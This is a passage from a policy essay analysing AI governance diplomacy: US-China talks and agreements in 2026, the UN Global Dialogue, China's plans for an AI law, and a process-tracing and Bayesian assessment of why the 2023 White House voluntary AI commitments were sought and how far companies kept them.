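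The record partly supports the reply. China signed the Bletchley declaration but refused to sign the more detailed ministerial statement at Seoul, as one would expect if it was only willing to sign something vague. Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva. In November 2024 they agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. TAG24 notes that little further cooperation followed until 2026. The two leaders might well have reached the nuclear weapons agreement without any AI summit.

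Rivalry does not explain as much as Abiri suggests, however. The G7 countries are allies, yet their Hiroshima code has no penalties. The Paris Call has none either, and neither China nor the United States signed it. The EU passed a binding law in the middle of the supposed race. Company resistance, divided legislatures and uncertainty about the technology would have produced weak agreements even without China. Rivalry does give opponents of stronger rules an argument they can use anywhere, including in countries with no realistic prospect of leading in AI.

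The US refusal to sign the Paris summit statement also shows that a government can reject even a vague text. Washington objected to the statement's politics, although it required almost nothing of signatories.

### The UN dialogue in Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, giving China part of the UN process it had asked for. All 193 UN members could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. The General Assembly had created both the dialogue and an independent scientific panel, which presented its first report at the meeting.

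The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suits China fairly well, since its diplomacy since 2023 has rested on the promise of access. It is less helpful to the governments that had hoped to lead with safety pledges, because most of the officials they were trying to persuade had other priorities.

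The scientific panel's report gives a reason to doubt how much the UN can achieve without the two leading powers. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The other 191 members can vote on principles, but they share only the remaining 10%. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some participants saw the meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

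### The Washington summit and the White House Accord

The United States and China mostly dealt with each other directly. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held its first session during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They held it under the existing arrangements for trade consultations. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested before the summer that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, but the same two officials were now responsible for both trade and AI.

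Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit the same week. On the morning of their meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. Xi then asked in his remarks at the White House that AI remain "under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). The newspaper also reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had called on the two governments to cooperate. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that Beijing was meanwhile trying to win over other countries with open-source AI.

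The visit ended with an agreement to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on Trump's term, "Super Intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), like the State Council, kept to "artificial intelligence".

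The Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out that neither government had settled what counts as an incident or what it would tell the other. The White House gave no date for opening the channel. Before the summit, Aalok Mehta of CSIS had predicted a hotline and said its usefulness would depend on who staffed it. A hotline still suits two rivals better than a pledge. It can work without enforcement because each side benefits from an accurate warning about a runaway model or an AI-driven attack. The warning might prevent a military response to an accident.

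On the day the agreement became public, Trump told reporters that the United States would not put brakes on AI. He said he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI, because a country in the lead does not "open it up", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he signed the White House Accord with six American companies. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) presents his refusal of joint safety work alongside the voluntary deal at home.

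Trump had kept only one of the aims that officials pursued in 2023, which was to answer domestic critics. He could present the Accord as proof that American companies were dealing with the risks, and the refusal as proof that China would gain nothing from it. He did not try to rally allies around the Accord's terms. The Accord was also nearly worthless as a signal to Beijing, because Chinese officials would have no access to the companies' auditors and Trump had just told them that he meant to stay ahead.

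### Shenzhen, November 2026

Treasury Secretary Bessent described a more cooperative policy on 10 November, saying that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Sunak had excluded China from discussions of pre-release testing in 2023. Comparing testing methods, however, is much more limited than giving each other access to models.

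Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. In public they kept to their usual positions. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He added that American laboratories still had to keep their lead (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

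This agreement is little more than a verbal assurance. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. They have not defined a "major" operation, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might count as human involvement. The understanding could still help if both militaries already want to avoid an automated war, because each would have less reason to hand decisions to machines for fear that the other had done so.

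On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", and joked that superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. Two months earlier he had wanted no guardrails at all. The new position is consistent with his Shenzhen speech against "globalist regulation" if he sees a deal between two powers as different from rules that all countries write together. Such a deal would leave out the UK, Japan and South Korea, which had used pledges and summits to earn a place in the discussion.

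The US Commerce Department again tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The United States and China set the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

### China's plans for an AI law

China has been discussing a general AI law since the West began collecting voluntary AI pledges. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, and continued to regulate AI one use at a time. On 3 November 2026 the national planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

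A Chinese law would be a more informative signal than the 2023 initiative, because complying would cost Chinese developers money and might delay their releases. Rules about what chatbots may tell the public would reveal little, since the Communist Party wants those anyway. A duty to test for catastrophic risks and hold back models that fail would be harder to dismiss, particularly if a regulator enforced it against a leading company such as DeepSeek. American officials would still need a way to confirm that enforcement.

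## Whether diplomacy or domestic risk reduction drove the deals

Governments used the pledges abroad to spread their own standards, to offer a lighter model than the EU's and to show leadership relative to China. None of these uses explains why officials asked companies for promises in the first place. There are three main possibilities:

1. Foreign positioning was decisive. Officials wanted something to show other governments, and without that audience they would not have sought the pledges.
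2. Domestic risk reduction was decisive. Officials worried about what AI might do to people at home, and would have sought much the same pledges if no other country had been watching.
3. Both were needed. The worry at home would not have produced a deal without the audience abroad, and the audience would not have produced one without the worry.

Each explanation is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Officials usually have several motives, so evidence that they cared about foreign opinion does not show that it was decisive. The claim that both motives were needed is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that the deal would have failed if either had been missing.

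### Motives and later uses

Governments often find new uses for policies they adopted for other reasons. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described a diplomatic use of the US voluntary commitments in a December 2024 interview, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He said that the G7's Hiroshima code was "built heavily upon the voluntary commitments our companies made to us", and that the mantra of American AI diplomacy was to "lead with substance".

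This insider account confirms what the shared wording of the two texts suggests, but it doesn't show why the White House called in the companies that spring. An official who wanted the pledges only to protect Americans could still have taken them to the G7 in the summer, because the text was ready and the companies had already accepted it.

The date of each piece of evidence therefore matters. The White House first asked for promises, then negotiated the text, announced it and promoted it abroad. How it promoted the promises abroad is weak evidence of why it first asked for them.

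### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for judging causes within a single case. The investigator works out what evidence each explanation predicts, then looks for it in documents, dates and testimony. Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under the others.

Stephen Van Evera's 1997 guide to methods for political science students describes a hoop test, which looks for something that must exist if an explanation is true. If foreign positioning was decisive, American officials must have spoken to foreign governments before the announcement. They did, so the explanation passes, but this proves little because many governments worried about AI's risks would have done the same.

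A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were true. An example would be an April 2023 memo proposing that the White House collect company promises so that it had a text for the G7. Such a memo would almost prove that diplomacy drove the deals, but failing to find one proves little, since governments keep such papers secret for decades. Most evidence is weaker, and Van Evera calls the weakest kind a straw in the wind.

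The explanations should have left different traces in at least five places.

| | Foreign positioning decisive | Domestic risk reduction decisive | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials start work because of a foreign event and announce the deal near another one | Work starts after an event at home and ends when companies agree | Work starts at home but stalls until a foreign event gives officials a reason to finish |
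| Wording | General terms that other governments can copy | Specific dangers to people at home | Specific dangers, in terms that foreign officials helped to write |
| Companies | Famous names, including foreign ones | Whoever builds the riskiest models | The riskiest developers, plus foreign ones that allies recruit |
| Monitoring | Enough to impress other governments, or none | Reports to domestic agencies, if officials have the power | Checks whose results allies can use |
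| Follow-up | Diplomats promote the text while work at home lapses | New rules, staff and budgets at home | Both kinds of work, even when they conflict |

It is hard to test whether the deals needed both diplomatic and domestic aims, because most of the evidence for that explanation would also fit the explanations that rely on one aim alone. Supporting it requires evidence of a time when one aim alone was failing to produce a deal.

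### Washington, March to July 2023

In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, demonstrated the new AI tools to the president on a laptop in the Oval Office. In *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, Levy (2024) attributes the administration's sudden urgency to ChatGPT, which was then about four months old.

On 4 May Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Biden dropped in. The White House (2023) said officials wanted to share their concerns about risks to individuals, society and national security. A White House (2023) list names ten participants from the administration, including the commerce secretary, the science adviser, the heads of domestic and economic policy, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, but nobody from the State Department. Foreign policy may still have come up, since Sullivan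 also dealt with it, but a meeting meant mainly to produce a diplomatic text would probably have included a diplomat. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) recalled her years protecting consumers as California's attorney general.

The evening before the meeting, a senior official briefed reporters, whose first questions were about other countries. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), the official said of the EU AI Act that "we don't see this as a race". This denial is weak evidence, because an official who did see a race would be unlikely to say so. Another reporter asked whether the world needed international standards for AI. The official called cooperation with the EU essential but said the administration had to take "one step at a time". This is better evidence that the pledges were not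 meant for a foreign audience, since an administration with that aim could easily have said it would lead on standards.

The dangers the official listed were mostly domestic. They included cyberattacks, bias in housing and hiring, surveillance, political deepfakes and job losses. The White House also announced a small promise from leading developers to let thousands of people test their models in August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

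By 9 June Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, had said that company commitments would come "relatively shortly". Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported that the administration had chosen the voluntary route partly because it feared regulation would be too slow. Later that month, top officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week, according to Fortune (2023). Biden also went to San Francisco to meet critics of the industry, including Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. In MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI*, a White House official explained the pace by saying "we don't want to solve yesterday's problem".

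These dates count against one version of the foreign explanation. The European Parliament's vote on its version of the AI Act cannot have prompted the pledges, because Zients spoke five days before it. China's rules for generative AI came out a month after the vote.

From the end of May, however, diplomatic events did matter. On 31 May, while the White House was still negotiating with the companies, American and EU officials announced that they would write a voluntary code for the G7. Some people in Washington therefore had a diplomatic use for the pledges before they were finished. This aim probably emerged too late to explain the first request, but early enough to influence the text and the decision to consult 20 governments. It may also have existed from the start, since G7 ministers had discussed AI in April.

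### The dangers in the text

The more specific a pledge is about a danger at home, the harder it is to explain as diplomacy. The passages on weapons and hacking are among the most specific in the document. Companies must give "significant attention" to whether a model makes it easier to develop, obtain or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and must test whether it can help people find and exploit software flaws.

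American officials and legislators were already worried about the risks of AI. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, reports that two senators had proposed a bill to examine whether advanced AI could help people make bioweapons. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, its researcher Caleb Withers pointed to earlier experiments. In one, researchers reversed an AI tool for discovering medicines and found thousands of potential chemical weapons. In another, a system built on GPT-4 designed and carried out chemistry experiments.

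The pledge to protect model weights followed private contacts between the government and the companies. Ee and O'Brien write that Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might steal leading models. The government had already briefed the laboratories on the threat. After the May meeting, the White House held another on cybersecurity at the companies' request. A private briefing wins no credit from foreign governments, so it is better evidence of concern about theft than anything in the public text. Although the concern was about a foreign rival, guarding against theft is a security measure and does not give a government influence over other states.

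Other parts of the text are hard to explain as risk reduction. The testing promises excluded models already in use, and Ee and O'Brien found no explanation of how test results should affect a company's decision to release a model. Companies promised to release weights only when they intended to, which Paul Scharre of CNAS called a "gaping hole". Meta had just released its Llama 2 models for anyone to download, and an uncensored version appeared online within a day.

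These gaps do not favour the diplomatic explanation, because both a government trying to impress its allies and one that cared only about danger at home would have wanted to close them. All seven companies had to consent, and they disagreed about releasing model weights. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggested in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* that the vague wording reflected what companies were willing to accept.

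Biden's speech at the announcement, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2023), is weak evidence of his motive. He spoke for about six minutes and mentioned other countries twice, to say that the G7 was focusing on the same thing and that he would work with allies on a common framework. Much of the rest was about children, privacy, jobs and democracy. But his immediate audience was American reporters and company leaders, so he would probably have given much the same speech whatever his motive.

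### The choice of companies

The White House started with four companies and added Amazon, Meta and Inflection. Tim Fist of CNAS judged that these seven included most of the developers with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems. This choice fits an administration worried about dangerous models, since one thinking mainly of foreign opinion had reason to include a Canadian or European company in July.

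The September round is more ambiguous, because several of its eight companies mainly sold chips or business software. A pledge to guard unreleased model weights means little for a company that seldom develops models. The administration may have wanted a longer list, which would have looked good in Washington and abroad. Officials had already told reporters on a call the day before the July announcement that other companies were welcome to join, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023).

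### The pledges as a step towards law

Biden called the pledges "a promising step" and said managing AI would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". Zients told NPR that they were "just a start" and that "we do need legislation". He expected another round of pledges as the technology changed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023). In September the White House said it was working with companies on immediate steps while it moved "urgently on regulatory action". The pledge document describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime".

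Such statements are easy to make, and an administration hoping to avoid regulation might have made them too. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* notes that the pledges could guide future rules, or forestall them if Congress saw less need to hurry.

The administration's next step is more informative. A little over three months after the announcement, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that the order built on the pledges and gave the government much more detailed information than the companies had promised to publish. He said its purpose was to make sure companies were actually doing the tests. Biden reviewed the order with his aides in the early weeks of the Israel-Hamas war, in a meeting that ran 70 minutes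 instead of 30. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the AP, in a story Fortune carried, that the president had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone".

The order also undercut the diplomats, who were still recommending that other governments use voluntary commitments. An administration that cared mostly about promoting its model abroad would have had a reason to avoid this contradiction, but this one put domestic risk reduction first.

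However, Biden signed the order on the day the G7 agreed the Hiroshima code and two days before the Bletchley summit, so diplomacy probably influenced when he signed, even if it had little to do with the reporting duty.

Two other domestic explanations do not require officials to have been very concerned about risk. The divided Congress was unlikely to pass a law soon, so voluntary pledges were among the few things the White House could obtain. ChatGPT's sudden popularity also put pressure on officials to act, and Bender suspected they wanted to "look like they're doing something". Both explanations count against foreign positioning as the decisive motive, because they would have produced pledges without any foreign audience. They also weaken the case for risk reduction, since an administration that only wanted to look busy would have made similar statements about danger.

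### What participants said about their motives

Buchanan gave his fullest account of the commitments' origins on the podcast in June 2024. He said the private sector had invented modern AI, whereas nuclear and space technology had come much more from government, so the question in 2023 was what relationship the government should have with the companies. Biden and Harris invited the chief executives in May to discuss "the need for voluntary commitments", and the companies returned in July with a text. Buchanan brought up foreign governments only later in the account, when he listed the G7 code, the UN resolution and the summits.

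He had reasons to tell it this way. He was speaking to a Washington audience in an election year, and he did not become special adviser until June 2023, although he had already worked on technology at the National Security Council. At CSIS, to an audience interested in foreign policy, he dwelt on the international uses. The two accounts are compatible, but his emphasis changed with his listeners. He also said that American officials had talked to the EU throughout the drafting of its law and did not agree with it on everything, but that is far from saying that the pledges were a response to the law.

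The companies had their own motives. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said on the day of the announcement that the pledges "create a model for other governments to follow". Meta operates in most of the world and stood to gain if other governments asked only for what it had already promised. Buchanan recalled that companies constantly told the government they did not want 193 different standards around the world. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that established firms like such arrangements because the rules will benefit them.

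The White House may have asked for promises because of risks at home, while some companies may have agreed partly to influence rules abroad. This is the easiest way to defend the view that the deals needed both motives. The evidence for it is still thin, because company statements written for the day of a White House ceremony usually praise the result. The companies also had domestic reasons to agree, such as avoiding stricter rules from Congress.

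### A worked example of weighing the evidence

Bayesian updating is a way of calculating how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The reader gives each explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. For an explanation H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ the sum of P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) over all the explanations

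The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. They compare the consultation of 20 governments before the announcement with the executive order that followed three months later. The three explanations are treated as equally likely at the start.

| Explanation | Starting belief | Chance of the consultation if true | Belief after the consultation | Chance of the order if true | Belief after both |
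|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign positioning decisive | 33% | 90% | 37.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Domestic risk reduction decisive | 33% | 60% | 25% | 70% | 32% |
| Both needed | 33% | 90% | 37.5% | 70% | 48% |

The consultation is very likely if officials wanted a foreign audience, and fairly likely even if they did not, because American companies sold their models in those countries and the G7 was already discussing AI. It therefore raises the probability that foreign positioning was decisive only from 33% to 37.5%. The order is harder to explain if the White House cared mainly about other governments, since those governments had not asked it to compel anything. With these numbers, the order alone lowers the probability from 33% to about 18%, a change more than three times as large as the one from the consultation.

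A sceptic may object that Biden timed the order to impress the guests at Bletchley, so an administration focused on foreign opinion would quite likely have issued it. If the chance that such an administration would issue the order is 60% instead of 30%, the final probabilities become 34% for foreign positioning, 26% for domestic risk reduction and 40% for both. The example also counts only the order's existence and leaves out its instruction to promote pledges abroad, which would be evidence of a foreign motive.

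"Both needed" gets the highest probability in these calculations largely because it is compatible with everything and started with the same probability as the simpler explanations. It requires two things to be true, so a reader might reasonably start it at 10% and the others at 45% each. If the chances of the evidence under each explanation stay the same, the probabilities after both pieces of evidence are 51% for domestic risk reduction, 33% for foreign positioning and 17% for both.

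Most of the other American evidence also suggests that the White House would probably have asked for something like these pledges without a foreign audience. Its work began with domestic officials after a domestic shock, and continued with compulsory reporting at home. The case for foreign influence is much stronger for the consultation, the plan for the G7 and the timing of the executive order.

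### How far the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 signers, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions that stay close to the original wording. For example, it split the promise on societal risks into four questions: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

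The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 on a question if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not or if the researchers found nothing. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored 13%, although it had signed only five months earlier. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%.

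| Promise | Average score | What the companies' documents showed |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks or data on origin | 92% | Companies that make no images or audio got full marks |
| Public reports | 64% | All described what their models can do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Two showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Two shared non-public information with the government |
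| Red-teaming | 35% | Two covered every risk on the White House list |
| AI for society's challenges | 35% | None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protection of model weights | 23% | Ten scored zero, and none of the main AI developers got full marks |

The paper's summary reports a figure of 17% for model weights, with 11 companies at zero, but its detailed results report 23%. The figures differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, has zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed results. Model weights are the weakest area in both versions.

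Some of the scores are too generous. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for meeting a minimum standard even where its other conduct conflicted with the pledge. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Other scores may be too harsh, because the companies promised to publish reports on their models but not proof that they had kept their other pledges. A company also has good reason not to describe its defences against theft.

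The study also cannot show how much the pledges changed, since OpenAI or Anthropic might have tested its models just as thoroughly without them. Bloomberg Government reported at the time that the package partly formalised measures the major firms were already taking. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signers publish a report after six months, partly to show which actions they would not have taken without the pledges.

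### Why weak follow-through says little about motive

These scores do not prove that the White House never cared about risk and wanted the pledges for show. They measure what companies did, and companies can fall short even when officials sincerely want safer models. They also cover only public evidence. An administration worried about weapons and theft would want to receive much of its information in private, and Biden's order required companies to report test results to the Commerce Department.

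The government chose to leave out monitoring, so that omission is a little more informative. Even so, it would have been likely whatever the motive. The White House was in a hurry, had no statute to rely on and needed the companies' consent. Compulsory disclosure also carries legal risk in the United States. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, cites a Maryland law that required online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, which the courts struck down because it violated the platforms' right to free speech. She thinks a law that forced AI companies to open up their data and models could meet similar objections.

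Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the chance of seeing no monitoring is 80% if foreign positioning was decisive and 70% if domestic risk reduction was. A reader who gave each explanation a 50% chance would, on seeing no monitoring, move to about 53% for foreign positioning.

Foreign positioning might even make monitoring more likely, because governments that American diplomats ask to copy the pledges will want to know whether they work. Michael Depp of CNAS thought it conspicuous in July 2023 that, despite Washington's conversations with other governments, few had issued similar commitments. Evidence that companies kept their word would have made the diplomats' job easier. The Hiroshima code, a diplomatic project from the start, eventually got a public reporting framework through the OECD, but the White House commitments never had one.

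Another of Biden's deals gives some support to the sceptics. In 2024 the White House obtained voluntary promises from AI developers and data providers to prevent AI from being used to make sexual images of people without their consent. Wang and colleagues find that these promises were better tailored to each company, with different duties for Meta and Microsoft because they run different platforms. Officials may have written more precise pledges on this mostly domestic subject because they cared more about results when American voters were the main audience. But they had also had a year to learn from the first attempt, and a narrow problem is easier to write rules for than frontier AI.

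The evidence for a diplomatic motive would be better if records showed that officials rejected a monitoring scheme because it would make the G7 less likely to accept the pledges. If they rejected it because companies threatened to withdraw, that would suggest weak bargaining power, which is compatible with any motive.

### The UK

The British summit was a diplomatic event, so it needed a foreign audience. Sunak's decision to invite China also makes more sense as a bid for international standing than as a way to reduce risk in Britain.

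The British agreement on testing models best fits the explanation that both diplomacy and domestic risk reduction were needed to reach a deal. Sunak's government had set up a taskforce to study frontier AI months before the Bletchley summit, which suggests that it was worried about the technology whether or not other governments came. But most of the companies whose models the taskforce wanted to examine were American, and no British law could compel them to cooperate. The summit brought together their chief executives, the American vice-president and the world's press, which gave Sunak an occasion to ask the companies publicly.

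The British follow-up supports this too. The government delayed its planned AI bill but kept paying for the institute that grew out of the taskforce. If it had wanted only a successful conference, it could have let the institute shrink afterwards.

### Japan

The evidence that worry about AI at home led Japan to make the Hiroshima code a priority is weak. Japan's guidelines for its own companies were voluntary before ChatGPT and stayed voluntary afterwards, and CSIS judged Japan's strategy to be more about interoperability than about reducing risk at home. Whether Japan would have written the code alone is a less useful question, because the code could not have existed without the other six members of the G7.

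The timing also suggests a diplomatic motive, because the process followed the G7's calendar. The code was guidance for developers in any country, so Japan did not choose companies in 2023, and the reporting framework came more than a year later. Foreign positioning was probably decisive in Japan, although Japan mostly wanted a compromise that suited its own preference for soft law.

### South Korea

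South Korea's legislators were working on a binding AI law long before the Seoul summit and passed one seven months after it. The government therefore did not need promises from Amazon or Zhipu to deal with risks at home. Its gains from the summit were mostly diplomatic, such as equal standing with the G7 governments.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promise not to develop or release a model if no safeguard can keep a severe risk below their own threshold. The Korean law has no such provision. An official who feared catastrophic misuse could have valued the promise for its own sake, and South Korea opened an AI safety institute in November 2024. But the UK co-hosted the summit and had been pressing the subject since the Bletchley summit, so the promise is as likely to reflect British concern as Korean.
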